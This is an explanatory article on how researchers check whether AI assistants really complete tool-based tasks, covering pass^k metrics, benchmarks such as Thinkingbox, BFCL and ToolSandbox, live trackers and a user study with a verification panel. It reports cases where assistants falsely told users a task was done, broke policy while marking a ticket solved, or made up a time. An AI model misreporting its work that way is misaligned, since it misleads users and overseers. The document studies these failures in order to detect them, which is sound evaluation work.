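Tasks are harder to design when the correct response is to refuse. If the lamp hadn't arrived yet, the policy would forbid the return, and the right final state could be the same as the starting state. An assistant that ignored the customer would then pass. Li and colleagues had reviewers confirm that each task's check rejects an attempt that does nothing. A refusal task can meet this requirement if the policy requires the assistant to record the refusal, for example in a support ticket. Li and colleagues also excluded tasks with several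 defensible outcomes, because each task has only one reference state. Real support work surely includes such cases, so the test covers only the part with clear answers.

### One success or twenty

A verdict applies to a single conversation. The assistant and the simulated customer are both language models whose wording varies between runs, so the same assistant can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Testers therefore repeat each task and report one of two quantities. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all *k* succeed, so the two are equal when *k* is 1.

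pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer can with code that has tests. It doesn't help a customer whose refund went to the wrong card, because the shop won't run her conversation ten times and pick the best result. pass^k shows whether the shop can rely on the assistant to handle the same request correctly every time.

Testers have to estimate both from a limited number of attempts. Let *n* be the number of attempts at a task, *s* the number that succeeded, and C(*n*, *k*) the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. Yao and colleagues use

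pass^k = C(*s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and average the results over all tasks.

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts at the lamp task, and *k* is 4. There are C(20, 4) = 4,845 ways to choose four of the attempts. All four succeeded in C(15, 4) = 1,365 of these choices, so pass^4 is 1365/4845, or about 0.28. Only C(5, 4) = 5 choices consist entirely of failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 5/4845, or about 0.999. The same 20 attempts therefore make the assistant look almost perfect under pass@4 but quite unreliable under pass^4.

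A simpler estimate raises the observed success rate to the power *k*. Here it gives 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, slightly above the 0.28 from Yao and colleagues' formula. The simpler estimate is too high on average, because lucky results raise it more than equally unlucky ones lower it. Li and colleagues use it because the other formula gives zero whenever a task has fewer than *k* successes, and so can't distinguish between weak models on hard tasks. The choice matters most when *k* equals the number of attempts. With 19 successes in 20 attempts, Yao and colleagues' formula gives a pass^20 of 0, while the simpler one gives 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

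Assistants with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete each task. If one assistant always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, and another has a 50% chance on every task, both have a pass@1 of 50%. But pass^4, the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed, is 50% for the first and about 6% for the second. In Yao and colleagues' original τ-bench results, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only around 25%.

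### What Thinkingbox found

Microsoft presented Thinkingbox in August 2026 with results for 12 models, and Li and colleagues' later results cover 18. Each model attempted each of the 507 tasks 20 times, for 10,140 attempts per model. The tasks come from five business domains: retail, travel, car insurance, internal IT support at an online bank, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. Retail tasks take an average of 4.4 actions and travel tasks 8.8. The travel company's policy is almost 3,700 words long. The records are synthetic, but the workflows follow patterns from confidential business cases. Li and colleagues don't claim that the tasks are representative of office work.

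Claude Opus 5 has the highest single-attempt success rate, 66.50%, and a published pass^20 of 47.53%. Kimi-K3, the best model with downloadable weights, drops much more, from 57.37% to 17.60%. The table below covers these two models and three others, and includes how many tasks each model always passed and how many it never passed.

| Model | pass@1 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Tasks never passed |
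|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

The published pass^20 values for Kimi-K3 and Claude Opus 5 probably come from different formulas. Kimi-K3 passed 68 of 507 tasks every time, or 13.4%, but its published value is 17.60% because the simpler formula gives partial credit for tasks with 19 or 18 successes. Claude Opus 5's 47.53% is exactly 241 of 507, with no visible partial credit. For GPT-5.4, Microsoft reports 25.25% and Li and colleagues report 30.62%, although both count the same 128 tasks with 20 successes. The number of tasks passed every time is a safer basis for comparison, and using it widens the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3.

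GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on one attempt, but Kimi-K3 is much less consistent across repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed some attempts and failed others on only 129 tasks, and it always passed or always failed the rest. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408 tasks. It succeeded at least once on nearly 94% of the tasks, so it can do most of them, but not reliably. A business could handle GPT-6 Astra's failures by sending certain kinds of request to an employee. This would help much less with Kimi-K3, because its failures are spread over most of the tasks.

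Results also depend heavily on the domain. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of its attempts in retail and 50% in travel, while Kimi-K3 passed 82% in retail and 41% in banking. Performance on other tasks with checkable results is a poor predictor of performance on Thinkingbox. o3-pro scored only 3 percentage points below GPT-5.4 on HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks, but 46 points below it on Thinkingbox.

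Li and colleagues also used the verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. After training on 187 other tasks, Qwen3.8-27B's single-attempt score rose from 51.70% to 60.78%.

### Failed attempts that look finished

Li and colleagues also tested how much a final-state check adds to simpler signs of completion. They counted how many of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models showed these signs. In 85%, the assistant ended the conversation with a final message that contained the completion marker and no open question. In 81% (64,586 attempts), it had also called a write tool at least once. In 67%, both conditions were met and the last tool result contained no explicit error.

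The 81% figure counts failed calls to write tools as well as successful ones. The 67% figure is a better estimate of how many failures someone would miss if they checked for a write call, a clean ending and no error at the end, but it also overlooks errors from earlier in the conversation. All three figures pool the failures of strong and weak models, so they give more weight to models that failed often. Even so, a shop that relied on such signs would have counted most of these failures as completed tasks.

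In the database comparison, 78% of the failures had at least one field with the wrong value, 25% were missing an expected record or change, and 43% had an extra one that the task didn't call for. These groups overlap because one attempt can contain several errors. Extra changes were common enough that it makes sense to check for them as well as for the requested ones.

Li and colleagues then sorted the failures of 14 models by their main symptom. On average, 80% involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup that the assistant didn't recover from. In 10%, a change went through but left the records wrong, in 7% the assistant ended without properly resolving the request, and in 3% it never attempted a necessary change. However, because the sorting rules give priority to unrecovered tool problems, an attempt with both a tool error and a wrong update counts only as a tool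 problem. The 80% may therefore overstate how often tool problems were the real cause.

In one case, a bank employee wanted to upgrade from read-only to write access in an internal application. The assistant's call failed with an error because the employee already had some form of access. The assistant should have removed the old access first, but instead it told the employee that it had made the upgrade. The final state had 12 access records instead of the intended 13, and the required support ticket was missing.

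In a car insurance case, a customer asked for more time to pay $210. The assistant looked up her history, which showed two payment arrangements in the past year, the most the policy allowed. The assistant granted a third anyway, told her the new due date and marked the ticket as solved. Every change went through without an error and the customer would have been pleased, so only a comparison with the policy or the reference state reveals the mistake.

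Another retail customer asked for an update on a support ticket about a package marked as delivered that had never reached her. The assistant found the ticket, correctly reported that it was still open, and offered to look into the shipment. The simulated customer said this solved her problem. The attempt still failed the final-state check, because the shop's policy requires such a ticket to be put on hold while the carrier investigates, and the assistant had left it open. The customer had never asked for that change, and a check based on her satisfaction would have passed the attempt.

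## How can completion be tracked while the conversation is still going on?

A final-state check runs after the conversation has ended, which can be too late. If the lamp shop's assistant returns the rug by mistake, an employee who notices at once may still be able to stop the courier. Live tracking also helps testers, because a final result doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. In studies, a verification panel can use live tracking to show participants which requirements the assistant has met so far.

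### Tracking what the customer wants

Conversational systems for booking hotels or trains existed before function calling, and many kept a running record called the dialogue state. It works like a form with fields that the designers chose in advance, and the system updates it after every user message. For the lamp customer, the form might contain "request: return", "order: 17", "item: lamp" and "refund to: G3". Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) explain in *ToolSandbox* that such systems derived their function calls from the form. A current language model writes the call directly and keeps track of the conversation only implicitly.

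MultiWOZ, a widely used dataset from 2018, contains about 10,000 written conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar topics. Researchers score systems on it with two measures. The inform rate is the share of conversations in which the system offers something that fits the user's wishes, such as a cheap hotel in the right part of town. The success rate is the share in which it also provides every detail the user asked for, such as the phone number. Both measures are based on what the system writes, not on a record of bookings.

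The lamp customer's form is complete as soon as she names the gift card, although the shop hasn't registered anything yet. Dialogue state tracking follows what the user wants, so a tracker for completion also has to follow what the assistant has done.

### BFCL's check after every turn

The multi-turn part of BFCL, the leaderboard from Patil and colleagues, tracks completion one user turn at a time. It has 800 conversations set in simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. The user's messages are fixed in advance, and the author has listed reference calls for each turn.

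*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes how the checker works, based on its code. The checker creates two copies of the simulated services as live objects in memory, then executes the model's calls on one and the reference calls on the other. After each turn, it checks that the public fields of the two copies are identical. It also checks that every result the reference calls returned in that turn appears, in any order, among the results the model has received so far. This second check is needed for lookups, which leave the state unchanged.

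A conversation can fail in four ways, which the table applies to the lamp task.

| Type of error | Lamp example (invented) |
|---|---|
| State mismatch | The rug has a return at the end of the turn |
| Missing result | The assistant never looks up order 17, although the reference calls do |
| Empty turn | The assistant asks "Are you sure?" and makes no call, although the author expected one |
| Step limit exceeded | The assistant repeats `get_order(17)` until the test cuts it off |

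BFCL fails the whole conversation if any turn fails. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it therefore gives credit for recovery within a turn but not across turns. An assistant that returned both items would pass if it cancelled the rug's return before replying, but fail if it cancelled it only after the customer objected, because the records would be wrong when the first turn ended.

The checker ignores how the assistant reached the state at the end of a turn, so deleting a file and creating it again isn't penalized. It also skips private fields, such as the assistant's current folder, so the assistant can move to the wrong folder without failing until a later call exposes the mistake.

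A bigger problem with the fixed script is that the user can't answer questions. Among the 734 turns in BFCL's basic category, Kovalenko and Redchych counted 322 in which the reference calls do something destructive, such as deleting a file or placing an order, without the user's confirmation. An assistant that followed the lamp shop's policy and waited for an explicit yes would fail these turns. Kovalenko and Redchych then added a simulated user who answers such questions. Even then, of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, no model completed more than 6 with the user confirming every such call.

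Half of BFCL's multi-turn conversations contain a turn in which the model lacks something it needs and should ask for it. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the checker skips that turn because the turn has no reference calls. In one conversation, the user wants to buy 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the company until the next message. Several models correctly guessed Apple and placed the order right away. The checker never examined the guess, but it failed these models for making no call in the next turn, where the reference calls place the order.

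Liu and Han compared two versions of each request, one with all the necessary information and one with something missing. A model should act only on the complete version, so always acting and always asking both score 50%. GPT-5.4 made the best decisions of seven models, with 80.7%, but it ranked sixth by BFCL's own score on the conversations with missing information. Adding an instruction to act without asking raised its BFCL scores by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with no detectable improvement in its decisions. A check after every turn can therefore reward an assistant for making calls when the script expects them, even if it is no better at deciding when to act.

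### Milestones and minefields

In ToolSandbox, which Lu and colleagues built at Apple, the simulated user improvises, so two attempts at the same task can take a different number of turns. Reference calls for each turn therefore wouldn't work. Instead, the task writer defines *milestones*, which are calls or states that must occur at some point. Milestones have a fixed order only where one depends on another.

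In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The assistant must turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order, and then call the function that sends the message. The message database must then contain a message with the correct phone number and roughly the expected text.

A program saves a snapshot of the databases and the conversation at every turn. It can then calculate how similar each snapshot is to each milestone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and search for the best way to assign milestones to snapshots in a permitted order:

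score₊ = max over *f* of (1/*m*) × Σ sim(*v*ᵢ, *f*(*v*ᵢ))

Here *m* is the number of milestones, *v*ᵢ is one of them, and *f*(*v*ᵢ) is the snapshot assigned to it. *Minefields* are events that must not happen. The program matches them in the same way to get score₋, and any match at all cancels the credit for the milestones:

score = score₊ if score₋ = 0; otherwise 0

Suppose the lamp task has two milestones: the call `get_order(17)` and, after it, a record with the lamp marked for return and the refund going to G3. A record's similarity is the geometric mean of its fields' similarities, so one completely wrong field makes it 0. If the refund goes to G4, the record's similarity is √(1 × 0) = 0, and the attempt scores 1/2 for the lookup alone. An assistant that returns the rug as well as the lamp still scores 1 on the milestones. The author can prevent this by making the rug's return a minefield,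 which brings the score to 0.

Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for impossible tasks. In one, the assistant could not find out the current time, and GPT-4 made up a time and used it in a calculation. But an assistant can also avoid minefields by doing very little. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 76.8 on the impossible tasks and GPT-4o only 42.0, although their averages over all tasks were 29.8 and 73.0. Lu and colleagues attribute such results to the weaker models' trouble with calling functions at all.

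Milestones can show how far a failed attempt got. In one case, GPT-4o fixed the phone's settings and found the user's location, but ran out of turns before finishing. Writing milestones takes a lot of work and requires knowing the tools well. A second person attempted the tasks to check the milestones, and at least four rounds of tests with models followed.

The formula has a weakness when used for live tracking, because it uses the best matching snapshot from anywhere in the conversation. If a tester recalculated score₊ after every turn, it could rise but never fall, since each new snapshot only adds another possible match. An assistant that returned the lamp and later cancelled the return would still get credit for returning it. ToolSandbox offers a guardrail that checks whether a database changed between two milestones, but the test's author has to add it.

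### A live tracker, step by step

A live tracker can combine required calls, state conditions and forbidden actions. It needs a record of every call that the application executes and access to the shop's records. After each executed call, it goes through five steps:

1. Log the call, its arguments, its result and any changes to the backend state.
2. If the call succeeded and matches a required call, tick that call.
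3. Test every state condition on the current records, including conditions that already have a tick.
4. Compare the call and the changes with the list of forbidden actions, and record any match.
5. Decide whether the verdict is final.

Let *R*(*t*) be 1 if the assistant has made every required call by step *t*, *S*(*t*) be 1 if every state condition holds at step *t*, and *F*(*t*) be 1 if a forbidden action has occurred by then. Each is otherwise 0. The provisional verdict is

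*V*(*t*) = *R*(*t*) × *S*(*t*) × (1 − *F*(*t*))

*R* and *F* can only change from 0 to 1, but *S* can change in both directions. Once *F* is 1, the attempt has failed for good. A pass can't be final while the assistant can still make calls, because any call could change the records.

Suppose the assistant misunderstands the lamp customer and returns both items. She says she wants to keep the rug, and the assistant cancels the rug's return. The tracker has one required call, `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)`, two state conditions, and a rule against returning the rug.

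| Executed call | Required call made? | Lamp has an active return to G3? | Rug has no active return? | Rule against returning the rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | No | No | Yes | Kept |
| `get_order(17)` | No | No | Yes | Kept |
| `return_item(17, [lamp, rug], G3)` | No | Yes | No | Broken |
| `cancel_return(17, [rug])` | No | Yes | Yes | Broken |

The required call is never ticked off, because the assistant never made a call with the lamp alone. To get it ticked, the assistant would have to cancel the lamp's return and register it again, which wouldn't help the customer. After the repair, both state conditions are true, but the rule is still broken. The customer has the return she wanted, yet *V* is 0 because of both the missing call and the broken rule. Removing the required call from the list would fix the first problem. Whether the broken rule should still count depends on how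 strict the shop wants to be about the rug.

A tick can also become outdated when a later call undoes the work. In another attempt, the assistant makes the right call, but when the customer then asks it to cancel her return of a vase from order 12, it cancels the lamp's return instead.

| Executed call | Required call made? | Lamp has an active return to G3? |
|---|---|---|
| `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)` | Yes | Yes |
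| `cancel_return(17, [lamp])` | Yes | No |

The required call stays marked as complete even though the return for the lamp no longer exists. The tracker can catch this mistake by checking the state condition, but only if it keeps checking after every call instead of stopping the first time the condition is true.

A final verdict sometimes has to wait until after the conversation ends. If the shop's software responds to `return_item` with the status "working", the return may still fail after the customer has left. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), which covers the training of a voice assistant, describes a scorer that allows for this. In an unfinished attempt, the scorer distinguishes between requirements the assistant has met, violations the assistant can't reverse, obligations that are still pending and conditions that no longer matter. It waits until a pending action's deadline and never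 rewards a claim of completion before the claim is true. In the lamp shop, the condition about G3 would stop mattering if order 17 turned out not to have arrived, because the policy would then forbid the return.

### Permanent and revocable ticks

Whether a tick should be permanent depends on what it stands for. An identity check is an event that nothing later in the conversation can undo, so its tick can stay. "The lamp has an active return" describes the current state of the records, so its tick has to disappear if the return is no longer active. The customer's yes is also an event, but it covers only the action she agreed to. The assistant needs a new yes before sending the refund to another card.

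Forbidden actions are harder to classify, because some are easy to repair and others aren't. Kovalenko and Redchych call a change destructive if it reaches other people or if nobody can undo it. They ran all 128 BFCL functions and found 49 that change something. Two people and two language models then judged which of those were destructive. All four agreed on 38 of the 49, but they were divided on questions such as whether overwriting a file counts as deleting data. Kovalenko and Redchych counted a function as destructive if any of the four did, which gave them 24.

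A live tracker could use the same distinction, keeping destructive violations on the record and withdrawing any other violation once the assistant has repaired it. Whether the rug return counts as destructive depends on the shop's systems. A return is easy to cancel while it exists only as a database entry, but not once a courier has been sent to the customer's home. If the shop isn't sure, keeping the violation on the record is safer. Counting destructive calls can also affect test results, since the leading model in Kovalenko and Redchych's comparison lost 14.5 points when they also counted those that the user hadn't requested.

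A tracker can also record the broken rule and the repaired state separately. The shop would then know that the customer got what she wanted and that the assistant needed a correction. Tool-Veritas, a test in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), similarly records completion on the first attempt separately from completion after a repair.

### One route or several

The tracker's author also has to decide how closely the assistant must follow the expected route. Requiring a fixed sequence has the same drawback as in call matching. In Microsoft's quiet-room task, an assistant would fail if it opened the support ticket first or repeated a lookup after a temporary error. It would pass in both cases if the tracker checked state conditions instead.

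Live tracking has an advantage over a check at the end when the order of calls matters. When the assistant calls `return_item`, the tracker can test whether a successful `get_order(17)` is already in the log and whether the customer has said yes. The author doesn't need to specify any other order. ToolSandbox takes this approach with its milestones, since the assistant may look up the contact before or after it turns on the cellular service.

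If the author has listed several complete routes, the tracker can keep a set of those still possible. If the customer wants to return both items, the author might accept either one call with both or a separate call for each. After `return_item(17, [lamp], G3)`, only the route with two calls remains, and the tracker waits for the call with the rug. The attempt fails when no route is left. This works for short tasks, but even a harmless detour removes a route if the author didn't foresee it.

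### When the customer changes her mind

The lamp's return is already registered when the customer writes, "Actually, I'll keep the lamp. Please return the rug instead." The assistant asks her to confirm, then cancels the lamp's return and returns the rug to G3. This is what she wants, but a tracker still using the original requirements would remove the lamp's tick and report the rug's return as forbidden.

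To handle this, the tracker has to store the requirements in versions. When the customer changes their mind, a new version replaces the old one, and the tracker checks each call against the version in force when the application executed it. The rule against returning the rug no longer applies to new calls. But if the assistant had returned the rug before the customer asked, that violation would stay in the log.

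BFCL can track completion during a conversation without a special mechanism because every user message is known in advance. In the conversation about the Apple shares, the reference calls first place the order and later cancel it. A condition such as "an order for 100 shares exists" should therefore be true after the order is placed and false after it is cancelled. BFCL handles both cases by using separate reference calls for each turn.

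Real customers and simulated users who improvise don't follow a script, so the tracker has to detect the change from the conversation. Dialogue state tracking helps here, because the tracker can start a new version of the requirements when the "item" field in the customer's form changes from "lamp" to "rug". But an error in the form then leads to a wrong verdict. If the customer writes, "Maybe I should have returned the rug as well," the tracker might mistake this for a request and remove the rule against returning the rug. It would be safer to change the requirements only after an explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy already requires before a return.

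### Giving credit for partial progress

Several recent methods measure progress instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) divides the user's goal into a checklist and scores each item at the end of the conversation as 1 (fulfilled), 0.5 (partly fulfilled) or 0. The total shows partial progress, which a single pass-or-fail result would not.

Counting satisfied conditions can mislead, though. The lamp task has two state conditions, one about the lamp and one about the rug. Before the assistant does anything, the rug's condition is true and the lamp's is false, so the score is 1 out of 2. If the assistant returns the lamp but also wrongly returns the rug, the lamp's condition becomes true and the rug's becomes false, so the score is still 1 out of 2. It is better to measure progress only by the conditions that are false at the start, and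 to treat the others as ToolSandbox treats minefields.

Another option is to record where an attempt first went wrong, as *Prefix Executability* (2026) does for 200 tasks from BFCL and 200 from ToolSandbox. It logs the first call that fails, the type of error and whether the assistant still completes the task, which distinguishes mistakes the assistant repaired from those that ended the attempt.

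A test that gives each failure only one label can easily lose the order of events. When *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test with 555 business tasks, labels a failure, it gives a wrong action priority over a forbidden one, and a forbidden one priority over a wrong final state. Wrong actions were the largest group for all 16 models, from 54 tasks for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 157 for Nemotron Super 3 120B. But an attempt with both a wrong action and a forbidden one counts only as a wrong action. A live log would show both actions and when each happened.

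In the Qwen-Audio training method, the program saves the conversation and the database when an attempt reaches a milestone, then measures progress by running several continuations from that point. If most of them succeed, the assistant was in a good position, and a failure in the original attempt probably came from what the assistant did after the milestone.

*DeltaTTG* (2026) trains models on recorded attempts to predict, from the conversation so far, either the final outcome or how much the assistant still has to write. A step counts as helpful if it lowers the estimate of remaining writing. These predictions could guide an assistant when nobody has written a checklist. But an assistant that is about to announce a refund it never made also has little left to write, so a low estimate can't replace a check of the records.

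## What does a live verification panel show, and what can it distort?

A live tracker can show its results to the tester or to the person talking with the assistant. In the second case, that person learns things an ordinary customer wouldn't know and may act on them. Gan, Held and Yang (2026) used such a display in *Putting HUMANS first*, a study of voice assistants. They mainly wanted to know whether a small set of test items can predict how much people like a model, so they used the panel as equipment and didn't test its effects.

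### From function call to panel

During the conversation, a verifier monitors the function calls and checks whether the assistant has reached the goal of the task. The system then sends two kinds of update to the participant's screen. One gives the call's name, arguments and result, and whether it succeeded. The other gives the verification status, which shows whether the calls are correct and whether the goal is complete.

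The two can disagree, for example when a call to `return_item` succeeds but sends the refund to the wrong gift card.

The left side of the participant's screen shows the task. For function-calling tasks, a panel on the right titled "Function Verification" tracks the required calls and the progress of the state check.

Gan and colleagues adapted 40 scenarios from the multi-turn part of BFCL. Eight involve travel booking, seven a file system, four job search and one smart home control. Calendars, shopping, social media and messaging have five each. Each scenario specifies the same six parts as the lamp task, including required actions, forbidden operations and an expected final state.

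In one scenario, the participant plays Alex, who has just been to a festival called FoodFest2025 and wants to post about it. The task card lists five steps, and the table reconstructs what a verifier could check for each.

| Step on the card | Call to look for | Condition on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Post about the festival, using only the hashtag #food2025 | A call that posts | A new post by Alex with that hashtag and no other |
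| Check for new posts from people Alex follows | A lookup | None |
| Retweet a new post about the festival | A retweet call | Alex has retweeted a festival post |
| Search for other posts with the hashtag | A search | None |
| Like the posts found | One call per post | Alex has liked those posts |

The festival's name differs from the required hashtag, so an assistant could easily post with the wrong hashtag, #FoodFest2025. A panel that checks only the function's name would still show a tick, even though the records would not meet the condition.

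Gan and colleagues mention required calls and the state check when they describe the panel, but not forbidden operations. A participant might therefore see every required step ticked without learning that the assistant had also liked an unrelated post.

### Who took part, and what they earned

The 776 participants were native English speakers in the United States. Each had one conversation of up to ten minutes with one of seven models from 2024 and 2025, chosen at random. Of these conversations, 20% were free chat, 40% had a topic with suggested goals, such as planning a week of meals and exercise, and 40% were function-calling tasks. The function-calling share would be about 310 conversations, but the results for these tasks cover 284.

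Participants received a $0.25 base payment, $0.25 per minute of conversation, $0.25 for written feedback, and $1 for completing their task. The completion bonus was therefore a quarter of the $4 maximum. Gan and colleagues don't explain who decided whether a participant had earned it, so the panel's result may or may not have affected pay.

Afterwards, participants rated the assistant from 1 to 6 on overall satisfaction, understanding, naturalness, response quality and task effectiveness. Their instructions were to be critical and to give a 6 only for outstanding experiences.

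### What the study found about completion

For the function-calling tasks, the study reports the average share of verifiable steps that each assistant completed, alongside the participants' ratings.

| Model | Steps completed | Task effectiveness | Overall satisfaction | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 67.7% | 4.77 | 4.80 | 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini with separate speech software | 64.1% | 4.64 | 4.27 | 45 |
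| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 61.2% | 4.34 | 4.43 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 55.7% | 3.80 | 3.52 | 44 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 44.0% | 2.91 | 3.03 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 36.6% | 3.93 | 3.73 | 45 |
| Ultravox-v0.4-ToolACE-8B | 30.1% | 2.58 | 2.50 | 36 |

Across all 284 conversations, the assistants completed about 52% of the steps on average. These models are old, so the percentages matter less than how they relate to the ratings.

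The paper doesn't report how often an assistant completed a whole task, how accurate the verifier was, or how the same tasks went without a panel. An average of 67.7% could mean that about two thirds of the conversations were complete successes and the rest complete failures, or that every conversation stopped two thirds of the way through. The actual results were probably somewhere in between. GPT-4o-audio-preview's standard error of 5.6 points over 44 conversations implies a standard deviation of about 37 points. A mix of only complete successes and complete failures would give about 47, so at least some conversations must have ended with part of the task done.

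Models that completed more steps generally got better ratings. Across the seven model averages in the table, steps completed has a correlation of 0.87 with overall satisfaction and 0.85 with task effectiveness. These correlations compare models, not individual conversations. With only seven points, a rough 95% interval for the satisfaction correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.98, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect.

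Even with a panel on the screen, participants didn't always rate an assistant as more effective when it completed more steps. Voxtral completed slightly more steps than Qwen3-Omni, a difference well within the margin of error, yet participants rated Qwen3-Omni a full point higher for task effectiveness. GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview's completion rate was 19 points higher than Qwen3-Omni's, but its ratings were slightly lower. Its voice may be part of the reason, because 31% of the dissatisfied comments about it mentioned an inconsistent voice or language.

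Over all 776 conversations, ratings of task effectiveness correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.781, the highest value among the four specific ratings. But both ratings are opinions that the same person gave on the same page, and more than half of the conversations had no function-calling task. The correlation therefore shows that people who felt well served also tended to be satisfied, not that the assistant had done what they asked.

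A language model sorted the 621 written comments that expressed dissatisfaction into categories, and a comment could belong to more than one. Robotic or unnatural speech was the most common complaint, at 42.8%. Task execution failure came second, with 147 comments, or 23.7%. One participant complained that the assistant kept reporting calendar errors, left them for the participant to fix, and never booked the meeting.

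Since most of the conversations had no function-calling task, 23.7% may understate how often such failures bothered people who had one. If all 147 comments came from the 284 function-calling conversations, about half of those participants complained about execution. But not every complaint describes a mistake by the assistant. One participant couldn't get a cheap flight on the chosen day and turned down the assistant's offers to change the date or add money to the card, so the assistant may have done everything right.

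Another 43 comments (6.9%) mentioned missing confirmation or progress information, but the paper doesn't report how many of these came from people who had the panel. Only four comments (0.6%) complained about unintended or premature actions, whereas 43% of failed attempts in Thinkingbox left an extra change in the database. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models are different, but people probably notice a missing booking much more easily than an unwanted change somewhere else.

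### Measured and perceived success

Researchers were comparing task success with user satisfaction long before language models could call functions. In the 1997 paper *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a method for evaluating spoken dialogue systems that measures the two separately, then estimates how much task success contributes to user satisfaction.

Each task has a key that lists the information the user and the system have to exchange. For a train enquiry, the key might contain Turin as the departure city, Milan as the destination, evening as the time of day, and 8 p.m. as the departure time. The evaluator compares the values from the conversation with the key and calculates

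κ = (*P*(*A*) − *P*(*E*)) / (1 − *P*(*E*))

where *P*(*A*) is the share of values that agree with the key and *P*(*E*) is the share that would agree by chance. In Walker and colleagues' invented data, system A gets 79.5% of the values right, system B gets 59%, and chance agreement is 7.9%. This gives κ = 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B.

Satisfaction comes from a survey. A regression then estimates how strongly it depends on κ and on costs such as the number of turns spent repairing misunderstandings. For the invented data, the result is

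performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

where N expresses a value as its distance from the average in standard deviations. System A is more successful, but its users spend much longer on repairs, so B comes out ahead. A measure of satisfaction can therefore favour the system that gets less right.

Like the form in dialogue state tracking, the key contains information, not database records. When Walker and colleagues extend the example to a user who wants to reserve a seat, they add a field for the type of request. That field is correct even if the system never makes the reservation.

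The 1997 method didn't ask users whether they thought they had completed the task, but later work with the same approach did. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, people used a spoken system called ELVIS to get information from their email. Afterwards they reported whether they thought they had completed the task and filled in a form with the information they had found. The form could have served as an objective measure, but the study used the users' opinion because earlier results had shown that perceived success predicted satisfaction better.

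However, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* found that objective task success did help predict satisfaction with TOOT, a train timetable system. Task success had a weight of 0.33, compared with −0.14 for conversation length, though speech recognition accuracy mattered more than either.

More recent evidence also suggests that people care about both task completion and other qualities of a conversation. In *AURA* (2025), participants chose between pairs of conversations from τ-bench. In the airline tasks, both models completed 26% of the tasks, and people tended to prefer conversations with a higher score for other qualities. In the retail tasks, the models had the same score for those qualities but completed 15% and 36% of the tasks, and completion strongly predicted which conversation people preferred.

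Companies should measure perceived success if they want to know whether customers will come back. It is a poor substitute for checking the records, though, because customers usually know only what the assistant tells them about those records. A verification panel gives customers a second source of information, so the ratings in the HUMANS study are not quite equivalent to perceived success in an ordinary conversation without a panel.

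### How the panel could change the outcome

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the panel affected the HUMANS results. The effects described here are inferences from the study's design.

The most direct distortion is that the panel shows people what is still missing. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant sends the refund to G4 and says everything is done. A customer without a panel would probably say thank you and leave. A customer who sees an unticked box next to "refund to G3" can object, and the assistant may then correct the mistake. If it does, the final-state check passes partly because the panel prompted the customer to object.

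A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant succeeds without help, *q* the chance that the person notices a failure on the panel and objects, and *r* the chance that the assistant then repairs it. The success rate with a panel is

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *r*

Suppose two assistants each succeed half of the time without help, and people using the panel notice 80% of failures. If the first assistant repairs 20% of the failures that people point out, its success rate rises to 58%. If the second repairs 80%, its rate rises to 82%. The panel therefore creates a 24-point gap between assistants that perform equally well without it. These higher rates may be what a tester wants to know if real customers will also have a panel. Otherwise, they exaggerate how well both assistants will do and favour the one that responds better to corrections.

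The verifier's mistakes also have more serious consequences when people can see them. If a check after the conversation wrongly reports a failure, the score is wrong but the records don't change. If a live panel wrongly shows that Alex hasn't posted about the festival, the participant may ask again, and the assistant may post a second time. An accurate but slow panel can cause the same repetition while a return still has the status "working". If the panel wrongly shows a tick, the participant has less reason to ask questions and may miss a mistake that the assistant could still have fixed.

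The $1 bonus was worth as much as four minutes of conversation, so it gave participants a reason to insist on the missing steps. But they were also paid for every minute they kept talking. Someone who finished the task after four minutes gave up $1.50 by leaving, and each further request gave the assistant another chance to change something. Real customers may give up sooner because nobody pays them to stay, or try harder because the $40 refund is their own money.

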